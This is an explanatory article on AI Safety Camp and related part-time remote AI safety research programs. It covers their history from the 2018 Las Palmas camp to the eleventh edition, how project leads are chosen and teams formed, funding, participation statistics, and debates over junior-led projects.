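# AI Safety Camp and remote volunteer research programs

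## What part-time, project-led research programs are

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online program in which small teams, most of them unpaid, work for about three months on projects that aim to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. It began in 2018 as a ten-day residential camp, and its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Research topics come from project leads rather than the organizers. Each lead applies with an idea, recruits a team and directs the work. The larger Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is also remote and part-time, but its newcomers work under more experienced researchers.

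### The shortage of first places

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and noticing when they don't. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Others study the computations inside models that produce their answers, or work out how to keep capable systems under human control. AI governance work covers laws, technical standards, company policies and treaties. In both kinds of work, beginners learn mostly by doing a project with someone who has done one before. Such people are scarce because the field is young, and senior researchers have limited time. Few organisations offer junior posts.

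Acceptance rates give some idea of how scarce places are. According to a May 2026 guide on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field publishes, cited in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), selective full-time programs accept about 3 to 10 percent of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20 percent. The AI company Anthropic accepts about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applications to its Fellows Program, or thirty-odd people. These rates probably exaggerate the shortage, since a person who applies to five programs is counted five times, and they don't show how many rejected applicants would have done good work.

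Distance is another obstacle. Anthropic (2026) notes, in a call for experienced technical people to join a paid residency, that most of its full-time research roles require a move to San Francisco. The best-known full-time fellowships are in Berkeley and London. To join one, someone with a job and a family in Lucknow would have to quit the job and move the family before knowing whether the work suits them.

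People can join a remote, part-time program without moving or quitting their jobs. The format doesn't by itself ease the shortage of supervisors, which AI Safety Camp (AISC) and SPAR address differently. SPAR asks experienced people for a few hours a week, while AISC lets people lead teams only slightly less experienced than they are. AISC's invitation to lead projects in the 2026 edition counted one year of a PhD, or one completed AI safety research program (including a previous AISC edition), as enough experience for a research project. This opens many more places, at some risk to the quality of the guidance.

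### The working parts

In a part-time, project-led research program, one person leads a small team on a project with a definite end product. Members meet by video call and work roughly 5 to 20 hours a week for about three months, with little or no pay. The work ends in a presentation or a write-up.

In AISC, the project lead proposes the project, picks the team and directs the work (some earlier editions had "research leads"). The other participants are team members. Organisers run the program by choosing among proposals, publishing the project list and keeping the calendar. An edition is one full run of the program, from proposals to final presentations, so "AISC11" means the eleventh edition. In SPAR, mentors supervise projects and mentees work on them.

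AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page set a commitment of ten hours a week for everyone, plus a weekly meeting, while SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lets mentees choose anything from 5 to 20 hours a week. Over the fourteen weeks of AISC11, ten hours a week adds up to 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, which is relevant when judging what these teams produce.

Participants who are paid receive a modest stipend, rather than a salary, to help them free up some time. When AISC11 opened for proposals, the organisers had no money for stipends and said that a new grant would cover them only for participants in low-income countries.

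Each AISC proposal also needs a theory of change, meaning an account of the steps by which the work would reduce risk from AI. Joel Christoph's AISC11 project, for example, concerned limits on computing power. Governments may one day cap the computing power that companies use to train AI models, and they could share out the capped amount through a market in permits. Christoph proposed to simulate such markets on the assumption that some companies misreport and inspectors miss things. A permit scheme that survives those conditions would be easier to enforce, and enforceable limits would weaken the pressure to build ever larger systems unsafely. Any of these steps could fail, and writing them down lets organisers and applicants see which ones to doubt.

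Stop/Pause AI projects aim to halt, slow or restrict AI development through campaigning, law, communication or research. In AISC11, one such team set out to contact and bring together hundreds of groups that already campaign against harms from AI, including artists and religious leaders. AISC11's 27 public projects also included work on detecting when a language model is planning far ahead.

Three similar formats are easy to confuse with part-time, project-led research programs. A taught course has a syllabus, and participants don't do projects of their own. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) describes a planned course with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. A hackathon fits a project into a couple of days, like the weekend "Sprints" described on Apart Research's *About* page, which are open to anyone. In a full-time fellowship,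 participants work together in person for the whole program, as fellows did for ten weeks in Berkeley and London in MATS's *Autumn 2026* program.

In a funding appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp described itself as part incubator and part talent funnel. The two purposes call for different evidence. An incubator succeeds if a few of its projects grow into something valuable, even when most come to nothing. A talent funnel succeeds if its participants go on to useful careers, but its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, is hard to establish. That effect is called conversion if a participant would never otherwise have entered the field, and acceleration if the participant was already on the way and arrived sooner. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AISC project, guessed in the same appeal that without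 the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later. This is an example of acceleration, though it rests on Gil's own estimate in a testimonial that the organisers chose to print.

### One project, from proposal to presentation

Sean Herrington's AISC11 project was about the arguments over "P(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability that a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Published guesses vary widely. Among computer scientists, Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 percent and Roman Yampolskiy's is above 99.99 percent. Herrington suspected that much of the disagreement came from unspoken assumptions. He proposed to map them and look for the smallest set that would have to be true for humans to go extinct. According to the summary in AI Safety Camp's published project list, the planned output was one or more posts on LessWrong.

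Prospective project leads had until September 28, 2025 to apply. Those who met the deadline were guaranteed at least one call with an organiser and had until October 19 to revise their plans, which the organisers then judged. They posted the accepted projects on November 1, a week later than planned, and took team member applications until November 23. Herrington, one of the leads, wanted people who knew the landscape of AI risk, could question their own assumptions and could simplify complicated arguments. Herrington did not list programming, which many other leads asked for. Leads had until December 21 to choose their teams. After an opening weekend on January 10 and 11, the teams worked until April 19, with final presentations tentatively scheduled for the following weekend.

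In May 2026 the team published an interactive tool, which Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains as a tree of probabilities. Let E be the feared event, within a period that the user picks, and let A be the set of possible worlds in which AI makes E more likely. Then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A).

If a user gives 80 percent to A, 10 percent to a catastrophe if A holds, and 2 percent if it does not, the total is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 8.4 percent. The tool also calculates how much the total depends on each entry. Here, raising the 10 percent to 20 would add 8 percentage points to the total, while raising the 80 percent to 90 would add less than one, so this user should focus on the 10 percent estimate. Further splits divide the AI-driven worlds by whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or from several and, if from one, whether that system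 has any internal model of the harm it is causing and whether it expects the harm to happen. A second feature compares two people's trees and identifies the entries that account for most of the gap between them.

The team wanted a structure that people of any outlook could accept, so they limited it to statements of probability theory. Readers on LessWrong were polite about the tool but doubted its choice of branches. Several thought it hardly mattered whether the AI "knows" it is dangerous. They wanted branches for the questions that drive their own estimates, such as whether present alignment techniques will keep working or whether governments will agree to a ban. The reply was that "AI" also covers older systems, such as an automated missile detector, which can do terrible damage without knowing it. This answers the objection to the existing branch, but it does less to address the missing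 ones. The formula holds for any way of dividing up the possible worlds, so its correctness is no reason to choose these divisions.

*Are we locked into P(doom)* (2026) is one team member's account of going in a different direction from the rest of the team. An early version of the shared tree had about a dozen entries on what an AI model can do and only two on the world around it. The member worked on those two, came to think that many of the other entries were disputes about definitions expressed as probabilities, and built a separate tool. It multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world can change at all, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they worsen faster than people can correct them. (Multiplying is valid only if the three are independent, or if each one assumes the ones before it.) An employer might have called the member back to the agreed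 plan, but a project lead has less leverage over volunteers, and in this case the team produced two tools.

The project delivered the promised post, the first of an intended series, along with working software that was not in the proposal. The tree does not provide the smallest set of assumptions needed for extinction, which was the original question. Herrington's team reported that building the tree led them to take more seriously the chance that powerful and otherwise well-meaning AIs might make mistakes.

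### Organisers and funders

Remmelt Ellen and Robert Kralisch ran AISC11. Ellen coordinates the Stop/Pause AI projects, and Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, coordinates the conceptual and technical ones. Organisers can also lead projects, as Ellen did at AISC11 with a circle for writers critical of AI firms. AI Safety Camp told donors that he also leads a separate effort with the researcher Anders Sandberg to formalise the idea that a generally capable AI could not be controlled. Ellen ran the ninth edition in 2024 with Linda Linsefors, and the two handled 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Linsefors has since returned to research, and AI Safety Camp has said that it misses having someone in her former role.

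Kairos is a nonprofit that took over SPAR from the Spring 2025 round. Kairos also runs Pathfinder, which supports AI safety groups at universities.

Four sources of money recur in the history of these programs. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants to individuals and young projects, and once paid for Kralisch's own research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is far larger than either and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund is a website where anyone can post a project and ask for donations. On the page for Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, pledges took effect only if they reached a minimum sum and Manifund approved the project. Otherwise, donors got their money back.

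### Where AISC and SPAR stand at the end of 2026

SPAR has grown quickly. Its Fall 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. For Spring 2026, which ran from February 16 to May 16, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects and added biosecurity to its subjects. In January 2026, SPAR told applicants to expect no further round until the fall. The call for mentors for that round, posted on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, had a deadline of July 17. Kairos has advertised for someone to head the program and make it "dramatically more ambitious".

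AI Safety Camp (AISC) is smaller and is preparing its twelfth edition. Early in 2026 it asked donors to pay for the organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. It also said it would examine each proposal's research assumptions more closely before acceptance and give more help to new projects on slowing AI development. At the start of November, cleverhack listed November 13 to 29 as the application period for joining teams. If the organisers keep to last year's calendar, project leads are choosing their teams in December and will start work with them in January 2027.

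## How AI Safety Camp changed from a ten-day camp to a three-month online program

AI Safety Camp began after Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been studying AI safety online for about a year, went to a conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to do research with. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard her describing the plan and wanted to join. Linsefors met Remmelt Ellen while couchsurfing, and they set up a Facebook group that soon brought in more organisers. Ellen and Linsefors write in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018) that the core team formed within a week.

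### The plan and the first camp

David Kristoffersson, another of the organisers, posted the group's plan on LessWrong on February 2, 2018, under the title *AI Safety Research Camp*. About twenty people would propose research questions, and experts from safety organisations would help narrow them down. Teams of three to five would then work online for several months, five to ten hours a week, with a weekly call. In July or August everyone would meet for two weeks to turn the results into draft papers.

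Experts' time was scarce, and informal enquiries had suggested that ongoing commitments would be harder to get, so the organisers planned to ask experts for a session or two of several hours at the start and comments on drafts at the end. Participants could explore a question from home in their spare hours, but finishing a project takes intensive communication, which the organisers thought was easier face to face. A fixed fortnight also limited how long participants had to work full-time. The organisers acknowledged the drawback that projects had to be quick to make progress on, close to existing work and easy to divide among several people, which favours small extensions of earlier papers over new approaches.

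The organisers first planned Gran Canaria as a rehearsal for the summer, with space for 12 people in a rented apartment. After 32 people applied, most of them good candidates, the organisers booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp three months early, in Las Palmas from April 12 to 22, 2018. AI Safety Camp's statistics differ slightly from the account by Ellen and Linsefors. They show 31 applicants, 27 acceptances (the account has 25), 20 attendees and five teams.

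Participants wrote down the topics they wanted to work on, and over a series of calls they formed teams around the most popular ones. They then prepared online for about six weeks so that nobody would have to spend the camp reading papers. At the camp in Las Palmas, the teams mostly worked side by side. They presented their ideas on the fourth day, took the seventh off and gave final presentations on the tenth.

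The organisers had trouble forming teams and finding advisers. They accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left participants unsure of their places, and then tried to settle topics and teams all at once. They didn't know which specialists they needed as advisers until the topics were chosen, but waiting until then risked getting answers too late, since many senior researchers were slow to reply. Both problems came from letting participants choose topics after they had been admitted, and they explain more of the camp's later history than the pandemic does.

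Most of the original organisers were exhausted afterwards and had no wish to lead another camp soon. Some of the participants took over.

### Prague and Madrid

The new organisers held the second camp at Louti, near Prague, from October 4 to 14, 2018, with help from the Czech effective altruism association. They kept the design of seven weeks of preparation in online study groups followed by ten days together. Twenty-seven people took part, in ten teams.

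Twenty-one of the participants filled in feedback forms, which AI Safety Camp compiled. They liked the ten-day camp but had more complaints about the weeks before it. One team lost momentum as soon as it formed, and nobody knew who was responsible for restoring it. Another became poorly coordinated because its members were travelling or moving house. One respondent said that doing mathematics over the internet is hard.

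Participants also complained about the topics. Many topics covered an interesting area but lacked a specific question, and one participant urged the organisers to require a clear research question before anyone picked a team. Another ended up in a group whose members had little in common except that their preferences matched nobody else's. The average score for topic generation was 3.19 out of 5, almost a full point lower than at Las Palmas. Each written comment came from one person, so the comments can't show how common each problem was, but the average covers all 21 forms.

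One Prague participant thought that being in the same place was vital for getting the team to agree on what it was doing, but not for doing the work. Another suggested that most teams might do better if they chose a project manager. Together, these comments imply that the program could run remotely if someone decided beforehand what the team would work on and took charge of it. The camp took more than four years to adopt this format.

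The organisers first considered holding the third camp in Blackpool, England, where a hotel offered researchers free accommodation, but they held it in Madrid from April 26 to May 5, 2019. It had 28 participants and nine teams. Seven of the people accepted were also organisers. In a later reply to donors on Manifund, Ellen called it one of the two lowest-quality editions. He was burned out at the time, and the teams were scattered across the rooms of a hotel.

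### Toronto, and the move online

The fourth camp was planned for Toronto and would have been the first outside Europe. The announcement, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020*, offered free room and board in early May 2020. When the pandemic made that impossible, the organisers kept the ten-day schedule and ran the camp by video from May 1 to 10, with 24 people in six teams. This is one of the two editions Ellen ranks lowest, and he gives the hurried switch as the reason. The switch left most of the Toronto budget unspent, and the organisers used that money to run the next edition, which received no new funding.

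AISC5 was the first edition to spread the work out, running for about 18 weeks from January 23 to May 30, 2021. It included coworking sprints and ended with a weekend of online presentations. The 22 participants still chose their own research proposals as teams, and some teams had an outside researcher as a mentor.

The online program resembles the old camp's preparation period, stretched to several months, more than the camp itself. The 2018 plan called for five to ten hours a week and a weekly meeting before the camp. AISC11 called for ten hours a week and a weekly meeting, with no camp at the end. The organisers had kept the preparation, which Prague participants had complained about, and dropped the camp, which they had enjoyed. The first edition went online because of the pandemic, not because anyone had found online work to be better, and the arguments for staying online came later.

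The organisers argued for the online format in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a December 2023 appeal to donors. They said that money otherwise spent on venues and plane tickets could go to participants, and that people could take part from their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job. They also said they might restart the in-person camp if they raised enough money, depending partly on an outside evaluation comparing the two versions.

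They had already gone back once, returning to Louti in October 2022 for AISC7, a ten-day retreat for 12 invited people, one of whom worked remotely. Part of the money came from an $85,000 grant that, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, was for both a virtual and a physical camp. A month after the retreat, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had funded some of the camp's grants, collapsed. The organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. Every edition since AISC7 has been online.

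### Who brings the project

Up to AISC5, the organisers used feedback forms to ask participants how well the generation of topics had worked. They dropped the question for AISC6, which ran from January to June 2022, noting that mentors had picked the topics. The change to mentor-picked topics therefore dates from that edition.

Adam Shimi, one of the camp's organisers, explained the new format in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, posted in November 2021. Mentors, including the established researchers John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo, would propose open problems and supervise participants' work on them. Participants would spend an hour on this work on normal workdays and seven hours on weekend sprint days. Shimi aimed the camp at people who had read enough to want to do alignment research but did not yet trust themselves to choose a problem.

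This reversed the original plan's assumption that newcomers would supply the ideas and experts would improve them. It also removed the adviser problem from Las Palmas, because each team started with an adviser and worked on that adviser's topic. But it required more supervision from the experts, whose time the founders had wanted to save. AISC6 had 13 teams, and a camp with twice as many would have needed to find many more mentors.

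From AISC8 on, the camp responded by looking for less senior people to lead projects. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* (2023) invited applicants to choose among 14 projects, each with a research lead who had written the proposal. The research lead belonged to the team, unlike a mentor, who supervises from outside. The lead did the same research as everyone else and decided what to do when the plan failed. A team coordinator, who could also be the research lead, kept the meetings going.

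Several of these leads had other ties to the camp. Ellen and Linsefors each led a project, as did Robert Kralisch, who later became an organiser, and Jacob Pfau, who had been on a team in AISC5.

In the announcement, the camp promised applicants an "experienced" research lead. In the appeal to donors at the end of 2023, the organisers said they looked for thoughtful leads who might one day become well-recognized researchers. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is closer to the minimum that the camp has asked of leads.

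The switch to lead-run projects took two editions. At AISC8 in 2023, leads supplied the projects, but the organisers still decided which applicants got in. For AISC9 in 2024, leads also began to pick their teams. *AI Safety Camp 2024* told people to write their applications with the lead of their favourite project in mind, since leads would now review them directly.

*Funding case AI Safety Camp* gives the organisers' reasons. Reviewing team applications had taken more time than any other part of running the program, and reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with for three months. The organisers could concentrate on helping leads think through their projects, and the leads would guide everyone else. The camp would also stop competing with other programs for mentors.

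These arguments come from a fundraising appeal made after the new format was in place, so they deserve some caution. The workload argument is easy to believe, though. In June 2023 the organisers had frozen a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors ran AISC9 as volunteers, and the two of them could hardly have matched 240 applicants to some thirty projects by themselves.

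At least one former participant, from the spring 2022 edition, supported the argument about mentors. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024, this person described the camp as an attempt to find a structure that works without established mentors. The camp relied on such mentors more in the spring 2022 edition than in any other.

The last change was to the title of the person leading each project. *AI Safety Camp 10*, the project list from October 2024, uses "project lead" where earlier editions had "research lead." The newer term suits a program in which some leads don't do research. For example, the first project in *AI Safety Camp 11*, a year later, was a YouTube channel for short videos.

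### The editions in figures

Most of the figures below come from AI Safety Camp's statistics, which stop at AISC10. From AISC8 on, the counts of applicants and participants include only team members, not leads.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Applicants | Joined | Teams | Who supplied the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Apr 12–22, 2018 | Las Palmas | 31 | 20 | 5 | Participants |
| AISC2 | Oct 4–14, 2018 | Louti, near Prague | 57 | 27 | 10 | Participants |
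| AISC3 | Apr 26–May 5, 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 28 | 9 | Participants (probably) |
| AISC4 | May 1–10, 2020 | Online, planned for Toronto | 36 | 24 | 6 | Participants (probably) |
| AISC5 | Jan 23–May 30, 2021 | Online | 39 | 22 | 6 (12 in the statistics) | Participants |
| AISC6 | Jan 15–Jun 5, 2022 | Online | 229 | 45 | 13 | Mentors |
| AISC7 | Oct 9–18, 2022 | Louti, near Prague | By invitation | 11, plus 1 remote | 3 | Unknown |
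| AISC8 | Mar 4–Jun 18, 2023 | Online | 219 | 65 | 14 (16 in the statistics) | Leads |
| AISC9 | Jan 13–Apr 25, 2024 | Online | 240 | 122 | 29 | Leads |
| AISC10 | Jan 11–Apr 20, 2025 | Online | 418 | 156 | 31 | Leads |
| AISC11 | Jan 10–Apr 27, 2026 | Online | Unknown | Unknown | 27 public projects | Leads |

"Probably" marks two editions for which the evidence is indirect: their feedback forms still asked about the generation of topics.

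The organisers' statistics overstate the number of teams in two editions. Six teams of three to five members presented their work at the end of AISC5. The statistics list twelve, which would have meant fewer than two people per team. For AISC8, the organisers announced 14 projects, and 14 teams reported at the end. The errors matter a little because the organisers gave donors the sum of these statistics, 74 teams for the first eight editions. The corrected total is 66.

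Other entries also have problems. The statistics list January 4 as the start of AISC8, but applications for its teams opened on January 5 and work began on March 4. The organisers report 159 participants for AISC9, presumably including leads, but the 122 team members, 24 newly admitted leads and about five returning leads add up to only about 151. The costs and feedback scores in the AISC10 entry are still copied from the previous year's. The dates of AISC11 and its total of 27 projects come from a third-party listing, Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. The closing date in that listing is late enough to include the final presentations, which were planned for the weekend after the teams' work ended.

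Even allowing for these flaws in the numbers, going online did not make the camp bigger. AISC4 and AISC5 had 24 and 22 participants, about as many as the residential camps. Growth began when participants no longer had to bring the projects. Applications rose from 39 to 229 for AISC6, the first edition to advertise mentors by name. Part of that rise may reflect growing interest in AI safety, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures.

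In the next two editions, applications barely changed, at 219 and 240, but the number of people joining teams rose from 45 in AISC6 to 65 and then 122. More people got in because there were more leads, and therefore more places. The organisers admitted 14 new leads for AISC8, 24 for AISC9 and 31 for AISC10.

The camp also became much easier to get into. It accepted 21 percent of applicants in AISC6, 37 percent in AISC8 and 65 percent in AISC9. The share fell to 41 percent for AISC10, when applications rose to 418. A program meant to let people test themselves can reasonably accept most applicants. But the people who joined in 2024 were selected much less strictly than those who joined in 2022, so a comparison of what the two groups later achieved would partly reflect the difference in selection rather than the change in format.

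The organisers give individual feedback on every proposal, and by 2024 this had replaced mentors as the main limit on the camp's size. When AI Safety Camp asked donors to fund AISC11, it proposed 25 projects with two organisers or 35 with three. AISC11 ended up with two organisers and 27 public projects.

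## How a project gets its lead, its plan and its team

AISC's organisers start preparing an edition in August, about five months before the teams begin work. Prospective leads apply in September, improve their proposals in October, take applications for their teams in November and choose members in December. This is the AISC10 calendar, which the organisers copied from AISC9. AISC11 followed much the same one.

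### Who may lead

To lead a research project in AISC11, a person needed a year of a PhD, a completed AI safety program or a research internship at an AI safety organisation, though AI Safety Camp was willing to count other research experience. An earlier edition of AISC is enough to qualify, so a team member can become a lead the following year. In comments that AI Safety Camp collected on its funding page, Karl von Wendt describes joining a team in 2022 and leading one in 2023, and Orpheus Lummis did the same in 2024 and 2025.

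To lead a campaign, applicants needed to have overseen similar work already, or to have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had. Someone hoping to help tech workers gain bargaining power, for instance, needed experience of organising workers. A year earlier, in the invitation for AISC10, AI Safety Camp had asked every lead for research experience, including those proposing to stop or pause AI development, although a year of a PhD does little to prepare someone to run a campaign. The newer rule fits the work better, but oddly, it lets campaign leads rely on their teammates' experience while research leads must have their own. And since the organisers judge proposals before teams exist, they may be accepting a campaign on the promise that experienced people will join.

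All leads must take an active part in their projects and spend at least ten hours a week on them, so a senior researcher cannot just supply an idea and check in once a month. The organisers say senior people are welcome, but probably few established researchers can spare a quarter of an ordinary working week for an outside project with little or no pay. The hours requirement may therefore do as much as the low experience requirement to keep the leads junior.

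### Writing the proposal

Applicants write their proposals on a template. In a version with examples from AISC9, AI Safety Camp tells them to write for a prospective team member, since the final text goes on the program's website. They may submit an unfinished draft, with the document open for comments.

Applicants start with a summary of 50 to 200 words. The organisers leave the main part fairly open, but suggest explaining how success would reduce the risk from advanced AI and what would have to be true of AI or of society for that to work. They also suggest listing the steps, starting with the first, and having a backup plan for whatever might go wrong. Applicants can describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project, which is useful for a part-time team because it settles in advance what to drop when time runs short.

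Applicants then name an end product, such as a paper, a blog post or a web tool, and say how they will share it. In a separate section on downsides, they consider whether the project could make the world worse, perhaps by spreading dangerous information or by helping companies build more capable AI. If the worst that can realistically happen is that nothing gets done, the organisers count the project as having no downside risk, even though several volunteers would have lost three months of evenings.

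The last part covers the team, which normally has three to five people including the lead, though a project can have more or fewer if that makes sense. Leads describe their own background, state their weekly hours and list the skills that every member needs. The organisers encourage them to think about which skills they lack, and to "dream big" about rare skills they would like to find. Members can bring expertise to a project if the lead knows to ask for it. Marcel Mir joined an AISC9 team that was developing a technical way to meet the European Union's rules on disclosing what data an AI model was trained on. Mir had just finished a law degree with a thesis on the EU's AI Act, and adapted the team's solution to copyright and data protection law.

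Leads can also recruit someone to handle administration. According to *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, each AISC9 team had to have a team coordinator as well as a lead. In the template, such roles are optional and the lead has final responsibility, so the lead has to step in if the person who schedules meetings stops doing it.

Sean Herrington's AISC11 project on P(doom) shows how little an accepted proposal can constrain a team. In the template's terms, the unambitious version of the project was to map the assumptions behind the disagreement, and the ambitious version was to find the smallest set that would imply human extinction. The downside section would have been easy to write, since a map of arguments doesn't help AI companies build anything. A part-time team could have produced the promised LessWrong posts.

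The team met the modest version of the goal. But building its interactive tools required programming, a skill Herrington had not asked applicants for. The project the team worked on in March was somewhat different from the one its members had applied to in November.

### Comments, a call and a decision

Applicants don't need an original idea, but they have to understand the one they propose and credit whoever thought of it. They could submit any number of proposals for AISC10 but only two for AISC11. A limit is sensible when every proposal gets individual feedback. At AISC9 one person could lead two projects, though the organisers advised against it. Since then the limit has been one.

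The organiser whose ideas are closest to the proposal works with the applicant, mainly by commenting on the document. Previous leads and a few other trusted people also comment. For AISC11, the comments, the guaranteed call and the applicant's revisions all had to happen in the three weeks after the first deadline.

Judging only the revised plan helps people who have a good idea but have never written a project plan, and it lets the organisers see how an applicant responds to criticism. But when several experienced readers have improved a plan, the organisers learn less from it about the person who will carry it out. If the plan fails in February, the lead has to make a new one, perhaps without those readers' help.

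The organisers apply four criteria. They ask whether success would make the world safer, and accept a wide range of views about AI on this question. They consider whether a remote team could do the work in three months, and may suggest a smaller goal within a very ambitious project. They reject anything they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. Finally, they assess whether the lead has the skills, commitment and time to avoid letting a team down.

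For what appears to be AISC11, AI Safety Camp told donors that Robert Kralisch had given feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19 of them, or 61 percent. (Remmelt Ellen handled the Stop/Pause projects separately.) If most of the 31 arrived near the deadline, as applications tend to, Kralisch had to review about ten a week, each with a call. In the discussion of an earlier funding appeal, AI Safety Camp also said that organisers spend more than half their time on general communications and logistics. At that pace, he would have had time to spot a missing step or an unrealistic goal, but much less time to read the literature in an unfamiliar subfield and find out whether someone had already answered the question.

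### Picking the team

Once the list is public, anyone can read the plans and apply to the projects they like. For AISC11, AI Safety Camp also let people submit one general application for all the projects. The organisers provide some structure and guidance for recruitment, but the leads decide which applications look promising, hold the interviews and make the final choice.

In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linda Linsefors writes that she would never ask a lead to accept someone they did not want. She counts 192 people accepted out of 420 applicants for AISC10, or 46 percent, while the program's own statistics give 41 percent. Both figures are lower than Kralisch's 61 percent acceptance rate for proposals a year later. Leading isn't necessarily easier than joining, since people who apply with an idea and some research experience are probably stronger applicants. But the competition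 is mostly for places on teams, and leads decide who gets them, including some leads who have never hired anyone.

Publishing all the projects in one list helps leads who have no reputation, because the list attracts far more attention than a single unknown person could. Many leads told Linsefors that they were impressed by the quality of their applicants. As a result, the lead is not always the most senior person on the team. AISC10's 31 teams had 156 members, an average of five per team besides the lead, which is above the template's normal range. Growing PauseAI, an AISC10 project led by Chris Gerrby, was closer to the usual size. AI Safety Camp (2025) later listed five people, including Gerrby, in its list of outputs.

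Rejected project lead applicants get personal feedback. There are too many rejected team applicants for that, so for AISC10 the organisers sent them a general email and introduced those who wanted it to other applicants living nearby.

### Should junior people direct volunteers?

Linsefors defends junior leads by starting with the program's purpose. She ranks learning by doing first among its benefits, then meeting collaborators, then the projects' direct results. She argues that some knowledge of how to do AI safety research comes only from trying it, and that an experienced mentor speeds this up but isn't necessary, or the field could never have started. She also thinks that senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than those in a mature field such as physics, and that it is valuable for some junior people to try out their own ideas.

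The argument from the field's beginnings has two weaknesses. The people who started AI safety research without mentors had years to work out how to do it, whereas an AISC team has about three months of evenings and weekends. Their success also doesn't show how many others tried the same thing and failed. The comparison with physics is better, but it depends on the project. A team trying to clarify a new concept may have few experts to consult. But if a team trains or tests models, an experienced engineer or statistician would catch many of the well-known mistakes it could make in experimental design, even with no background in AI safety.

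Her other argument is about scale. Letting leads choose their teams saves the organisers work, and they judge projects against a minimum standard rather than against each other, so an edition can grow with the number of acceptable proposals. In a reply to donors, Linsefors accepted that people would find many of the projects weak, though she expected them to disagree about which ones. Far more people want to work on AI safety than there are openings, and she thinks many of them would learn more from a less than ideal project than on their own.

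For most applicants that is probably the right comparison. A stricter AISC would have fewer projects and so fewer places, and more than half of AISC10's applicants already didn't get one. But a bad project wastes its volunteers' time. At ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, five team members spend 700 hours on a question that one person chose.

A project's research question may be weak, and newcomers who join because the topic excites them will struggle to notice that the answer wouldn't matter. Scoping can also go wrong. Linsefors reports that some leads, against her explicit warnings, left the project partly open and let the team help decide what to do. She would like to see more of this, because the program lost something when participants stopped helping to create the projects. She thinks this is harder, though, and would expect more from leads who attempt it.

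Errors in the work are the hardest problem to guard against. The four criteria, the comments and the call all come before the team exists. After that, the calendar includes weekly team meetings and a final presentation, but no expert review of the results. A team may still find an outside reader or submit a paper to a journal or conference. If it does neither, and nobody on the team knows the subject well, a mistake can easily remain in the final write-up.

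### What past participants said about mentors

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) reports that the obvious remedy, an experienced mentor for every team, was of surprisingly little value to participants unless the mentor put in the hours, and most understandably did not. Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a physics PhD, wrote it after interviewing a sample of AISC participants and mentors in early 2022. Teams made their own decisions, and the typical mentor was an "occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report.

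Steiner had expected the camp to be mainly a way for people to signal their skills to future employers, with research second. After the interviews, Steiner's personal impression was that about 35 percent of the camp's value came from letting people test whether the work suited them, 30 percent from signalling and 15 percent from the research. Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they had not been as ambitious as they could have been. They wanted to make something they were proud of, and often they most valued what they had learned about themselves.

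The interviewees also differed from many of today's participants. Steiner found them knowledgeable and technically able, and thought the camp was full of people who had already thought about AI safety for a year or more. Such people can manage without much supervision. The interviewees came from editions in which teams chose their own topics, and Steiner had spoken to nobody from AISC6, where mentors supplied the topics. Steiner suspected that the organisers made this change because some teams had chosen bad projects and got into trouble, but wasn't convinced that better topics would outweigh the effect on how engaged the teams and mentors were.

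The camp's program coordinator largely agreed in a reply about the first five editions, but added that the connections people made had mattered a lot to some careers. The reply also helps explain why mentors had done poorly. Before AISC6, the organisers matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor. They mostly gave teams a list of willing people to contact once they had settled on a topic. A mentor who joins that late can contribute little besides comments.

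While AISC6 was still running, its coordinator called progress mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three were somewhat to very positive. At least half of the teams had ended up exploring angles that their mentors had not planned. The coordinator guessed that this much mentoring was somewhat more likely than not to raise total research output, compared with quick comments on a proposal and a later draft, but thought it made a real change of direction in the field less likely. The coordinator agreed that a mentor and a team might produce just as much over the few months of an edition by working separately on different topics.

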